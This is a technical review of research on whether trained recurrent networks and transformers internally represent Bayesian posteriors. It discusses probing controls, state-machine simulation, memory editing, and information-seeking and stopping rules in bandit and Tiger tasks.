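Neuroscientists had already explained the dopamine activity of these mice with a model that computes the posterior explicitly and predicts reward as a weighted sum of its probabilities. Dopamine activity resembles the model's prediction errors, the differences between predicted and actual reward. The dopamine response to a reward was weaker the later the reward came if it was certain, but stronger if it might be omitted, as one would expect if the mice had begun to doubt it would come. Hennig and colleagues found that the prediction errors of their trained networks were nearly identical to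 those of the belief-based model, although the training made no use of beliefs.

They then fitted linear probes to reconstruct the posterior from the memory states of networks with 50 units. R² was 0.61 when the reward was certain and 0.67 when it might be omitted, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 for the same networks before training. The rise is informative because the networks were trained to predict one number, while the posterior has 25. But accurate reward prediction did not require a good linear reconstruction of the posterior, since networks with only two units also predicted reward accurately and their reconstructions were much poorer.

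In another task, rewards were small in some five-trial blocks and large in others, and the network had to infer the current kind of block from the rewards. Its memory settled into a different resting pattern for each kind, much as the posterior does. If the researchers withheld all input for long enough, both patterns decayed into the same one. The posterior would not decay, because a lack of input is no evidence about the kind of block. The network's patterns stayed distinct for at least as long as the longest delay in training, so the decay did not hurt its performance there.

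### Transformers

Most of the evidence on transformers comes from networks trained to predict the next item in a sequence. This training encourages a network to track the posterior more directly than training on reward does, because the best prediction is an average of the predictions for each possible hidden state, weighted by the states' posterior probabilities.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. After at least 15,000 symbols, linear probes could recover the posterior from the models' activations better than they could recover shuffled or random posteriors. In one of the processes, the posterior and the probabilities of the next symbol are linear functions of each other, so linear probes cannot show whether a model represents the hidden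 state or only its own next prediction.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) is closer to reinforcement learning. It trained a transformer on sequences of behaviour in a small grid, then froze the weights before using the model for reinforcement learning. Linear probes of the deeper layers could identify which subgoal the behaviour was serving at each moment, although the data didn't label the subgoals. The probes did worse when the first stage of training had lasted more than 100,000 steps. The network contained this information before it received any reward, so the result can't show whether training on reward alone would have produced it.

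### An agent that only keeps records

*Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, hypothesizes that the memories of trained agents implement approximate Bayesian inference. It tested this by probing recurrent networks in two environments where the experimenter could see the true state but the agent could not. In both, the probes reconstructed belief states that closely matched the true belief states. This shows that the memory contains the information needed for the posterior, which is weaker than showing that it implements inference.

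An agent that only stored its observations would pass the same test if the probe were strong enough, but the probe would then be doing all the inference. Mutual information between the memory and the posterior can't distinguish this agent from one that computes the posterior at every step, because the stored observations fully determine the posterior and so already give the maximum value.

Such an agent's memory does not need to grow. Suppose the agent plays a one-armed bandit and remembers a single number x, which starts at zero. After each pull, it replaces x with (x + y)/2, where y is 1 for a payout and 0 for a failure. The binary digits of x after the point then list the results, latest first. After a payout, a failure and two more payouts, x is 0.1101 in binary, or 0.8125. The rule for updating x does not use Bayes' rule and was not learned through training.

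| Four results, in order | x in binary | x in decimal | Expected payout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| payout, failure, payout, payout | 0.1101 | 0.8125 | 67% |
| failure, failure, failure, payout | 0.1000 | 0.5 | 33% |
| payout, payout, payout, failure | 0.0111 | 0.4375 | 67% |

The expected rates are calculated by assuming that all payout rates were equally likely at the start. A probe can recover them exactly from x only by extracting the digits and counting the ones. A linear probe can't do this, because 0.5 and 0.4375 are close together but correspond to very different expected rates. It still predicts the expected rate from x with an R² of 0.85 after four pulls and 0.66 after twenty. A linear probe can therefore score fairly well even when the memory does no inference.

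*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) proves a general version of this for a running average of the observations, in which the old average has weight λ and the new observation has weight 1 − λ. If λ is a rational number between 0 and 1 and the vectors that represent the observations are linearly independent, two different finite histories never produce the same average, so the complete history can be recovered from the average. However, two histories with the same last m observations have averages at most √2·λ^m apart, so a function that treats them differently may have to be extremely steep.

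These averages also work as memory for agents trained on reward. In a T-Maze, an agent with this fixed memory handled much longer delays than one that received only its last few observations. Any inference in such an agent happens in the layers that read the memory.

### The reservoir effect

Untrained networks can pass decoding tests for a similar reason. A recurrent network with random weights responds to each input with a pattern of activity that changes and fades over many steps. Different recent histories leave different patterns, and if there are enough units, a linear readout can combine their activity to approximate many functions of the history. Engineers use this in reservoir computing, where they train only the readout and leave the random network unchanged. The posterior is one of these functions, so a probe can decode it from an untrained network.

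Hennig and colleagues tested this by freezing the random recurrent weights and training only the weights that turn the memory state into a prediction of reward. When the overall strength of the random weights was suitable, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as fully trained ones, and linear probes could recover the posterior from them. In their tasks, much of the posterior concerns how long ago the last odour or reward came, which a slowly fading response records automatically. The effect also grows with the size of the network, so trained and untrained networks must have the same number of units for a fair comparison.

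Transformers show the effect too. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four hidden states, varying how clearly the visible symbols revealed the state. The networks came within about 0.02 nats per symbol of the best possible prediction loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). He then applied the same linear probe to the trained network, an identical network with its random initial weights, and a plain list of the last four symbols. The table gives the error of each decoded posterior, measured as its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, which is zero when the two are identical.

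| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | R², trained network | Error, trained network | Error, untrained network | Error, last four symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.000401 |

The trained network's R² of 0.925 is not evidence that training created a representation of the posterior, because the untrained network scored almost as high and the list of symbols scored higher. The scores don't show that the trained networks lack such a representation either. The errors in the last row are small for every source, probably because symbols that carry little information hardly move the posterior.

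### Controls and what they rule out

The simplest control is to shuffle the posteriors among the examples, fit the probe again and test it on correctly matched pairs. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses it to check that a probe isn't flexible enough to fit any target. This control can't rule out the reservoir effect, because shuffling also destroys the real relationship between an untrained network's activity and the posterior.

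Using a linear probe limits how much inference the probe itself can do. It also makes a success more relevant to behaviour, since a later layer of the network could read the posterior just as easily, though it may not do so or benefit from it. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared several ways of giving an agent the posterior from a particle filter, with the rest of the agent unchanged. Encodings that allowed an accurate reconstruction of the posterior were not necessarily good inputs for choosing actions. A linear probe can also miss a posterior that the network stores in a nonlinear form and might still use.

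A comparison with an untrained network shows how much of the score comes from training. Training raised the score from 0.41 to 0.67 in Hennig and colleagues' work, but the transformers in the table show no clear rise. Even a clear rise could occur without Bayesian updating if the network has only learned to retain useful observations for longer. Baselines built from recent observations show when the posterior is so easy to compute from the input that decoding it is weak evidence of Bayesian updating.

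A probe's results also depend on what it is asked to predict. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a language model on text with eight hidden states and compared it with control models. Probing one control gave a low R² for the posterior but still identified the current hidden state more often than chance. Success at identifying the most likely state is therefore not evidence of well-calibrated probabilities.

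Adding irrelevant variables tests whether a network stores everything it observes. Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four randomly drifting numbers that had no effect on movement or reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. An agent that recorded its whole history would keep all the information about these numbers. In most of the networks, mutual information with the posterior for the extra numbers fell during training, while mutual information with the posterior for the original task rose. In the T-Maze, both trends continued long after the return had reached its maximum. One kind of network kept its information about the extra number in that task, and with four extra numbers it never learned the task well.

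The forgetting was only partial. With four irrelevant numbers added to the T-Maze, the memory still held more bits about them than about the maze, because they carried much more information. *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) found that agents with memory wrongly assigned value to irrelevant parts of the history, which corrupted their choices. An agent that kept raw records of only the relevant observations would also pass the test with irrelevant variables, without inferring anything.

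Examining how the memory changes over time is a control that comes closer to testing updating. Hennig and colleagues measured how long the memory took to return to its resting state after an odour and after a reward. In the task with omitted rewards, the posterior returns to rest about 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes, and somewhat sooner after a reward. Every trained network also took longer after an odour than after a reward. The random networks that had done well on the linear probe took around 200 steps after either event. Their activity did not change as the posterior does, even though a readout could recover the posterior from it. This control compares only how long two responses last, so state-machine simulation, which compares the updates themselves, is a stricter test.

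## Comparing a trained agent's computation with Bayes' rule

A recurrent network and a Bayes filter are both state machines. At each step, such a machine takes an input x_t, produces an output y_t and replaces its old state s_{t−1} with a new one. Two functions describe it completely:

y_t = f(x_t, s_{t−1})

s_t = g(x_t, s_{t−1})

For a trained network, s is the memory state and y gives the probabilities of the possible actions. For a Bayesian agent, s is the belief state, g is Bayes' rule and f selects the best action. We can ask whether the two perform the same computation even if the network's state is several hundred activations and the Bayesian agent's is four counts.

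### Simulation in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues took their answer from theoretical computer science. Machine M simulates machine N if some function φ assigns a state of M to every state of N such that:

- updates agree: if an input takes N from s to s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′);
- outputs agree: for any input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) produce the same output.

The machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

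Two machines can make identical predictions while storing different information. In this example, both predict the next toss of a coin whose bias is unknown, with all biases equally likely at the start. The Bayesian machine stores the numbers of heads and tails, while the recording machine stores the whole sequence and recounts it for every prediction.

The Bayesian machine simulates the recorder, where φ is the function that counts the heads and tails in a sequence. For example, φ maps heads-tails-heads to two heads and one tail. After another head, the recorder holds heads-tails-heads-heads and the Bayesian machine holds three heads and one tail, which is the count φ gives for the new sequence.

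The recorder does not simulate the Bayesian machine. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian machine in the same state but put the recorder in two different states. φ can assign only one recorder state to "two heads, one tail", and whichever it assigns, the updates will disagree for the other order. After 20 tosses, the Bayesian machine has 21 possible states and the recorder has 1,048,576.

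Mapping a network's states onto Bayesian states is a weak test by itself, because an agent that only keeps records can pass it. The part of the test that compares states is the same as decoding the posterior with a nonlinear probe. Mapping Bayesian states onto the network's states detects an agent that only keeps records. If both mappings succeed exactly, each belief state the agent can reach corresponds to one memory state, and the network's update function is Bayes' rule in different coordinates.

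### The procedure

Trained networks have continuous states and never match a Bayesian agent perfectly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how closely each machine simulates the other:

1. Feed the same inputs to both machines and record their states at every step. In a bandit task the inputs are actions and rewards, which the trained network generates by playing.
2. Reduce the network's memory state to its n leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most, where n is the number of quantities in the Bayesian state. Rescale the states of both machines.
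3. Train a small neural network φ to predict M's state from N's. Its mean squared error on new episodes is the state dissimilarity, D_s.
4. Put the predicted state φ(s) into M, let M produce an output from it, and compare that with N's output. The difference is the output dissimilarity, D_o.
5. Exchange the machines and repeat steps 3 and 4.

In prediction tasks, D_o is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two machines' predictions, summed over the episode. In bandit tasks, it is the difference in reward, because several policies may be equally good and differences between them that don't affect reward should not count.

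### Recurrent networks on predictions and bandits

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks for which the Bayesian solution is tractable. They trained ten LSTMs, recurrent networks with gates that control what they keep in memory, on each task. Ten of the tasks were prediction tasks, in which the network observed coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from an exponential or Gaussian distribution, and gave probabilities for the next observation. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps and had newly drawn parameters. The bandit agents learned from reward, while the prediction agents learned from their prediction errors.

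The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. For a coin with a uniform prior, the divergence from the Bayesian predictions over an episode fell from 3.18 before training to 0.006 afterwards. The networks learned to handle some parts of the episode before others. The ten networks for each task behaved differently early in training, then converged on the Bayesian behaviour, which is the evidence for calling Bayes-optimal agents fixed points of training.

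The simulation worked much better in one direction than in the other. For the bandits, the table gives median differences in reward across the ten networks. The first two columns of figures compare the network itself with the Bayes-optimal agent.

| Bandit | Untrained network | Trained network | D_o, network mapped to Bayesian | D_o, Bayesian mapped to network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout or failure, same prior for both arms | 0.109 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
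| Payout or failure, one arm usually better | 0.151 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian rewards, arms often far apart | 0.415 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.430 |
| Gaussian rewards, arms close together | 0.083 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.068 |

The Bayesian agent did as well as the network when it received states translated from the network. But in three of the four bandits, when the network received states translated from the Bayesian agent, the difference in reward was about as large as the gap between an untrained network and the optimum.

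Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks work at least partly like the recorder in the coin example. The networks' memory states may differ after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads even though the predictions are the same. The memory state would then be a sufficient summary but not a minimal one.

The method may have caused some of the failure. To put a Bayesian state into the network, the researchers set only the leading principal components and left the others at their average values. In the first bandit in the table, four components accounted for 96% of the variation in the memory state, but the remaining 4% could still affect the choice of arm. Directly comparing the memory states after reordered sequences would separate the two explanations.

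One conference reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper could not tell how much of the structural similarity was due to φ, itself a flexible neural network. Low state dissimilarity is weak evidence on the bandits, where untrained networks often scored about as well because of the reservoir effect. The output comparison is stronger evidence, since untrained networks did badly on it when mapped to the Bayesian agent. Another reviewer asked why anyone would expect a different result on such simple problems, and thought the failed direction might matter more than Mikulik and colleagues acknowledged. If the extra distinctions in memory reflect accidental patterns in the training data, the network could depart from the Bayesian agent on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

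### Adding a prediction objective

Kuo and colleagues tested whether a different training objective would make the summary more compact. Their baseline was an ordinary RL² agent, which learns its memory and policy from reward. Its recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task, and the bottleneck is the policy's only input.

The predictive agent has the same recurrent layer and bottleneck. The bottleneck, however, encodes a probability distribution q_t over a set of internal variables m, and two extra modules use m and the chosen action to predict the next observation and the next reward. Training adjusts the recurrent layer, the bottleneck and these modules to maximise

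E[log p(o_{t+1}|m_t,a_t) + log p(r_{t+1}|m_t,a_t)] − 0.01 · KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The expectation rewards accurate predictions. The last term penalises the agent for changing q from one step to the next, so a change that doesn't improve the predictions only adds to the penalty. This encourages the agent to ignore the order of coin tosses, whereas training on reward alone does not. Reward is used only to train the policy that reads the bottleneck.

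The tasks required more varied belief updates than ordinary bandits do. In "dynamic" bandits, each arm switched at random between a higher and a lower payout rate, so old evidence gradually became less useful. In the cart task, the agent moved along a track towards a goal hidden at position +1 or −1, and its reward was a noisy measure of how close it was to the goal.

The Tiger task, in which the agent can listen before opening one of two doors, shows most clearly what an agent loses by updating wrongly. In this version, opening the tiger's door costs 100 and opening the other, which hides a treasure, earns 10. Listening costs 1, and the agent hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability q. If it has heard the tiger k more times on the left than on the right, the odds that the tiger is on the left are

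(q/(1−q))^k

An agent that is right about the tiger with probability p expects a reward of 10p − 100(1−p) from opening the other door, which is positive only if p is above 91%. A lead of two reports is enough when q = 0.8, since it raises p to 94%, but when q = 0.7 the agent needs a lead of three, which raises p to 93%.

In the dynamic version, the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at every step. Before each new report, the agent must therefore replace p with 0.9p + 0.1(1−p), which moves the probability towards 50%. With q = 0.7, three reports in a row for the same door now give a probability of only 88%. An agent that ignored the tiger's movements would calculate 93% and open a door, expecting to gain 2.0 but losing 3.4 on average. The probability passes 91% only after five consecutive matching reports, and further matching reports cannot raise it above about 92%.

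This was the hardest of the Tiger settings, and the only one in which just the predictive agent came close to the Bayes-optimal return. In the easier settings, as in the bandits with fixed or switching rates and the cart task, both agents approached it. (On one further task, where an arm's payout identifies the best arm, only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy.)

Kuo and colleagues then applied state-machine simulation, using inputs generated by the Bayes-optimal agent instead of the trained network. The table gives the state dissimilarity for the bottleneck layer, multiplied by 100.

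| Task | Agent mapped to Bayesian: reward only | Agent mapped to Bayesian: predictive | Bayesian mapped to agent: reward only | Bayesian mapped to agent: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, fixed rates | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Bandit, both arms switch alike | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, q = 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger, q = 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, q = 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
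| Cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In every row, the predictive agent's bottleneck was easier to reconstruct from the belief state than that of the agent trained only on reward, so it contained less information that the belief state does not determine. The same was true in the hardest Tiger setting (2.3 against 7.1). However, the posterior was often slightly easier to recover from the reward-only agent. On these tasks, that agent's bottleneck contained the necessary information mixed with other information about the history.

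The size of a squared error depends on the scale of the activations, and Kuo and colleagues do not describe the rescaling that Mikulik and colleagues used, so a difference in scale could account for part of the gap between the agents. A more important limit is that only the recurrent layer, not the bottleneck, carries information to the next step. The recurrent layer's state remained hard to reconstruct from the belief state in both agents, and on the fixed bandit the predictive agent's recurrent layer had the higher dissimilarity, 21.4 against 11.4. The predictive agent's memory is therefore not compact, although the agent extracts a compact summary from it at each step.

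Two ablations, each changing one part of the training, help locate the cause. Removing the penalty on changes in q made the bottleneck less like the belief state on most tasks, but slightly more like it on the dynamic bandit. In the hardest Tiger setting, this change raised the output dissimilarity from about 2 to 28, with very large differences between runs. Training the recurrent layer on both reward and prediction brought no consistent improvement. A narrow layer alone was not enough, since the baseline had one of the same size.

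The compact summary thus came mainly from learning to predict, and the baseline suggests that training on reward alone usually doesn't produce one. The results also don't prove that compactness solved the hardest Tiger task. Predicting every observation also gives the network far more feedback than occasional large rewards do, which could have made training easier whatever the summary's form.

### Whether the summary has to be minimal

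A network whose memory distinguishes heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads could still count as updating by Bayes' rule if every memory state determines a posterior and each new observation changes that posterior as the rule requires. Many memory states may then correspond to the same posterior, just as a statistician can apply Bayes' rule correctly while also keeping a record of the data. A minimal memory, with one state per posterior, would store less information but would not be required for Bayesian updating.

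The recording machine also meets this standard. Its recorded sequence determines the posterior, and adding a toss changes that posterior correctly. But the machine updates its memory only by copying down the toss, and it does all the inference later, when it counts the sequence to make a prediction. If "Bayesian updating" means something a memory does from step to step, mapping the network onto the Bayesian agent can't show that the network does it.

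Minimality can usefully be treated as a matter of degree. After 20 tosses, a network whose memory distinguishes 50 classes of sequences has combined most of the evidence, while one whose memory distinguishes a million has combined almost none. Mapping the Bayesian agent onto the network shows roughly where the network lies between these extremes. The mapping is too strict as a pass-or-fail test, because a memory with one irrelevant extra number would fail.

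A transformer's memory grows with the history, so it cannot be minimal, but its actions may still depend only on a minimal statistic. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives this for bandits under assumptions about the transformer. The order of the results does not affect the likelihood of a history, so the probabilities of the transformer's next action depend only on how many times each arm was pulled and how many times it paid out. For Gaussian rewards with a known variance, they depend only on each arm's number of pulls and total reward. A particular trained transformer may not satisfy the paper's assumptions about transformers.

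One can test the effect of order directly by presenting the same evidence in different sequences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on language models that recommend flights to a user and have to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. Shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change how often the fine-tuned models agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant. A recording machine with a good readout would also pass this test, but a network that overweights recent evidence would fail it.

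### Editing the memory

Simulation and decoding relate memory states to posteriors, but a network may contain a posterior that doesn't affect its actions. An experimenter can test for this by changing the posterior in the network's memory and observing what the network does next.

Suppose an agent in the Tiger task with q = 0.8 and a stationary tiger has heard the tiger on the left twice, so the posterior probability that it is there is 94%. The experimenter replaces the part of the agent's memory that encodes this probability with the pattern for 50%. If the agent acts on its posterior, it should go back to listening. An edit can also test updating. If the experimenter writes in the pattern for 80% on the left and the agent next hears the tiger on the right, Bayes' rule gives 50%, and the memory should change to the pattern for 50%.

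Measuring D_o already involves an edit of this kind, because it puts Bayesian states into the network. This edit is limited, since the inserted state always matches the network's input history. A stronger test inserts a posterior that the history does not support. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* sets a similar standard for transformers: proposed internal states must reproduce the transitions in new data, and editing a particular state must have the effects specific to that state.

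Most of the successful edits have been in networks that predict sequences. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained small transformers on the combined output of two interacting random processes. They replaced a network's encoded belief about one process with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the Bayesian prediction for the new belief, and partial edits gave intermediate predictions. Such edits did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

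*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports similar results for ordinary language models. Writing a new posterior into the activations at the last ten positions of a sequence moved the next prediction towards the one that posterior implies, especially in the final third of the layers, while inserting a random posterior did not. But the next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the posterior, so editing the posterior also changes any prediction encoded in the activations. It is still unclear whether the rest of the posterior influences later predictions.

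Predicting a symbol is also a simpler use of a posterior than choosing an action. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied choice in two versions of the same language model, one fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations and the other on the flights that users actually preferred. They edited each model by inserting the activation pattern for a strong preference, such as one for low prices. A response was correct if the model's recommendation changed when the assistant's would change under the new belief, and stayed the same otherwise. With these two cases weighted equally, the model trained on Bayesian recommendations responded correctly 77% of the time. The model trained on true preferences did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance, although probes could decode beliefs from both models.

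Even in the more successful model, a belief could be decoded from the upper layers, but editing it there had no effect. Editing a single position and layer also did nothing, and the researchers had to change 33 positions across eight layers to have an effect. They suspected that the model does not pass a running posterior from one round to the next, and tested this by restricting its attention. Accuracy fell from 84% to 56% when information could flow only from round to round, and to 68% when the model could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once. Both restrictions disrupted the model's normal computation, but the smaller drop in the second case suggests that the model works more by pooling the evidence than by updating step by step.

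Other edits have had mixed results. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying the belief a model had not acted on shifted its decision in the intended direction significantly more often than chance. The test scored only the direction of each shift, so it can't show whether the model weighed the belief as a Bayesian would. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) examined language-model agents that keep track of files while issuing commands. At the last position of the prompt, replacing the directions from which a probe reads the tracked state recovered at most 2% of the effect of replacing the entire activation. Replacing a direction fitted to the action recovered most of that effect. The agents' choice of command therefore depended very little on the representation the probe found.

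The clearest example in an agent trained by reinforcement learning concerns plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a recurrent agent that pushes boxes around a grid. Probes could read from its memory which squares it planned to step on and where it planned to push the boxes. When the researchers took the pattern that marks a square as never used in the plan and added it at the squares on a short route, the agent formed a longer plan and carried it out. Changing what a reward-trained agent's memory encodes can therefore redirect its behavior. However, a plan describes what the agent will do rather than what is probably true, as a posterior would, and the experiment did not involve combining noisy observations.

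## Choosing what to observe and when to stop

An agent can also use its posterior to decide what to observe next and whether another observation is worth making. In the Tiger task, the agent's only decision about observing is when to stop, because listening is its only way to learn. In other tasks, the agent chooses among sources of evidence that differ in reliability, relevance and the penalty for using them.

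### What an observation is worth

Suppose that an agent with belief state b must eventually make a decision d, such as which door to open, and let R(b,d) be the expected reward for that decision. The value of information from consulting a source a is

VOI(a) = Σ_o P(o|b,a) max_d R(b_{a,o},d) − max_d R(b,d)

where b_{a,o} is the belief state after the agent has seen the result o. This value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it sees. It is zero if no possible result would change the decision.

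Expected information gain leaves reward out. It is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief state:

IG(a) = H(b) − Σ_o P(o|b,a) H(b_{a,o})

The two measures can disagree. In a version of the Tiger task, reports are 80% accurate and the agent can walk away for a reward of 0. One report raises the probability that the tiger is behind a particular door from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.28 bits. But the report has no value, because opening the other door would still have an expected reward of −12 and the agent would walk away whichever report it heard. Two reports together have a value of 2.4, because they agree 68% of the time and opening a door then has an expected reward of 3.5. This exceeds the 2 that listening twice subtracts from the agent's reward. An agent that judged each report on its own would never listen, so computing the value of information properly means looking several observations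 ahead.

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, which an agent can reduce by using information gain to help choose its actions. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, describe a family of rules that weigh an action's information gain I against its one-step regret Δ. The regret is the reward the action is expected to lose compared with the best action for the true hidden state. The rules minimise Δ^(1/α) / I^(1/α−1). When α is 1, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and as α approaches 0, it gives increasing weight to information.

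Hirling and colleagues also computed the optimal policy for a pair of coins whose odds depend on a hidden state. One coin wins 70% or 30% of the time, and the other wins 55% or 45% of the time. For some beliefs about the state, it is optimal to choose the 70/30 coin because it is more informative, even though the other coin has the higher expected payout. The range of these beliefs widens as future rewards count for more.

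### When to stop

Choosing when to stop observing is called optimal stopping. The classic solution for two hypotheses is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The observer adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the observations and stops when the total crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Setting these thresholds at about log((1−β)/α) and log(β/(1−α)) keeps the two error rates near α and β. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided that the observations are independent and their distributions are known.

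In the Tiger task, reaching a threshold means hearing a certain number more reports for one door than for the other. In the table, reports are 80% accurate, the episode ends when the agent opens a door, and later rewards are not discounted.

| Rule | Average number of reports | Correct door | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open at a lead of 1 | 1.0 | 80.0% | −13.0 |
| Open at a lead of 2 | 2.9 | 94.1% | 0.6 |
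| Open at a lead of 3 | 4.8 | 98.5% | 3.5 |
| Open at a lead of 4 | 6.6 | 99.6% | 3.0 |
| Listen 5 times, then open | 5.0 | 94.2% | −1.4 |
| Listen 7 times, then open | 7.0 | 96.7% | −0.7 |

Opening a door has a positive expected reward at a lead of two, but waiting for a lead of three is better. Listening exactly five times is about as accurate as waiting for a lead of two but takes 70% more reports. Seven is the best fixed number of reports, but its average reward is still negative. An agent that always listens seven times wastes reports when the early ones agree and opens a door too soon when the reports are almost evenly split.

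### Behaviour that resembles information-seeking

Information-seeking is adaptive if the agent's next query, and its decision to stop, depend on what it has learned so far and on what another observation would be worth. An agent can collect useful evidence without doing this. It may explore at random or follow a fixed schedule of queries whatever the results. It may also seek novelty, preferring sources that it has rarely tried or whose results it predicts badly.

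One of Hirling and colleagues' problems separates novelty from information. One coin is known to be fair, and the other has a hidden win rate of either 70% or 30%. The fair coin's result is maximally unpredictable, so an agent that seeks unpredictable results would keep tossing it forever. But its information gain is zero, because its results have the same distribution whichever win rate the other coin has. When the two rates are equally likely, tossing the other coin gains 0.12 bits.

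In a symmetric problem, one coin wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Both coins are equally informative, so an agent that always tosses the coin that looks better gathers as much evidence as any other agent could. A good score on this task is therefore not evidence that the agent seeks information.

### Paying for an answer

Kuo and colleagues designed a task in which getting information means giving up a measurable amount of immediate reward. Their "oracle bandit" has eleven arms. One of the first ten, chosen at random for each episode, is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a tenth of the target's index, so a reward of 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target.

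Asking the oracle gives an average reward of (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1.0)/10 = 0.55, while a blind pull of one of the other ten arms gives an average of (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4. An agent that maximizes only its next reward would therefore never ask. But the oracle's answer removes all 3.32 bits of uncertainty about the target, while a blind pull removes only 0.47 bits on average.

Over a long episode, an agent that asks once and then pulls the target loses 5 − 0.55 = 4.45 compared with an agent that knew the target from the start. An agent that tries the ten arms one by one makes 4.5 wrong pulls on average before it finds the target, and each wrong pull loses 4, for an average total of 18. With only three untried arms left, trying them one by one would lose 4 on average, so asking would no longer be worthwhile.

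Kuo and colleagues' episodes last only six pulls, so blind search often runs out of time before it finds the target. It loses 15.6 on average, leaving a return of 14.4 (ignoring their mild discount). Asking first returns 0.55 + 5 × 5 = 25.55. Even with two pulls left, asking returns 5.55, compared with 3.2 for blind search. With one pull left, asking is useless because the agent has no time to act on the answer.

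The plain recurrent agent, trained only on reward, learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently. The predictive agent did both. Pulling the oracle first is right in every episode, so an agent can learn it as a habit. The plain agent was inconsistent on the second pull, which has to depend on the oracle's answer.

The failure may have come from difficulty using the answer rather than from poor exploration. The answer arrives as a single number, which the network has to convert into one of ten separate actions. Wang and colleagues had earlier used a similar task that gave the answer more explicitly, with a separate input for each arm. Predicting rewards gives a network direct practice at this conversion, because once it has the answer, it can predict the next pull's payout only by comparing the chosen arm with the answer.

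### Training a network to ask and to stop

In the oracle bandit, the agent earns reward while it learns. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, consider tasks in which only the final answer counts, such as naming the arm with the highest average payout. Their method is called In-Context Pure Explorer, or ICPE. They train it for either of two goals:

- with a fixed budget, the agent makes N queries and then answers, and should be right as often as possible;
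- with fixed confidence, the agent chooses when to stop, and should make as few queries as possible while being wrong in at most a fraction δ of episodes.

After collecting data D, the agent's best answer is the most probable hypothesis, which is correct with probability max_H P(H|D). For the fixed-budget goal, the reward is therefore this probability, given after the last query. On average, this equals a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the policy with the highest average reward is also the most accurate.

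For the fixed-confidence goal, each query reduces the reward by 1 and stopping adds λ max_H P(H|D). Training raises λ while the agent is wrong too often and lowers it while the agent is more accurate than required. If λ is 20 and the agent can make only one more query, the query is worth making if it is expected to raise the largest probability by more than five percentage points. This is the same value-of-information calculation as before, with correct answers as the reward.

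ICPE uses two transformers. The inference network takes the history and outputs a probability for each hypothesis. The researchers train it on the correct answers, penalising it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true hypothesis. The query network estimates the long-run reward of each possible query and of stopping, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Its reward comes from the inference network's probabilities. ICPE therefore learns its posterior from correct answers, which an agent trained only on reward doesn't get. Its results are evidence that a network can learn which queries to make, but not that it would learn the posterior from reward alone.

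The appendices to the preprint of *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describe a fixed-budget implementation with a different reward, the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true hypothesis. The two rewards aren't equivalent in general, although the paper treats them as if they were. If the inference network is accurate, the average logarithm is the negative entropy of the posterior, so this version maximises information gain. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% would earn a higher average reward than 60%, 20% and 20%, even though the agent is more likely to answer correctly with the second set.

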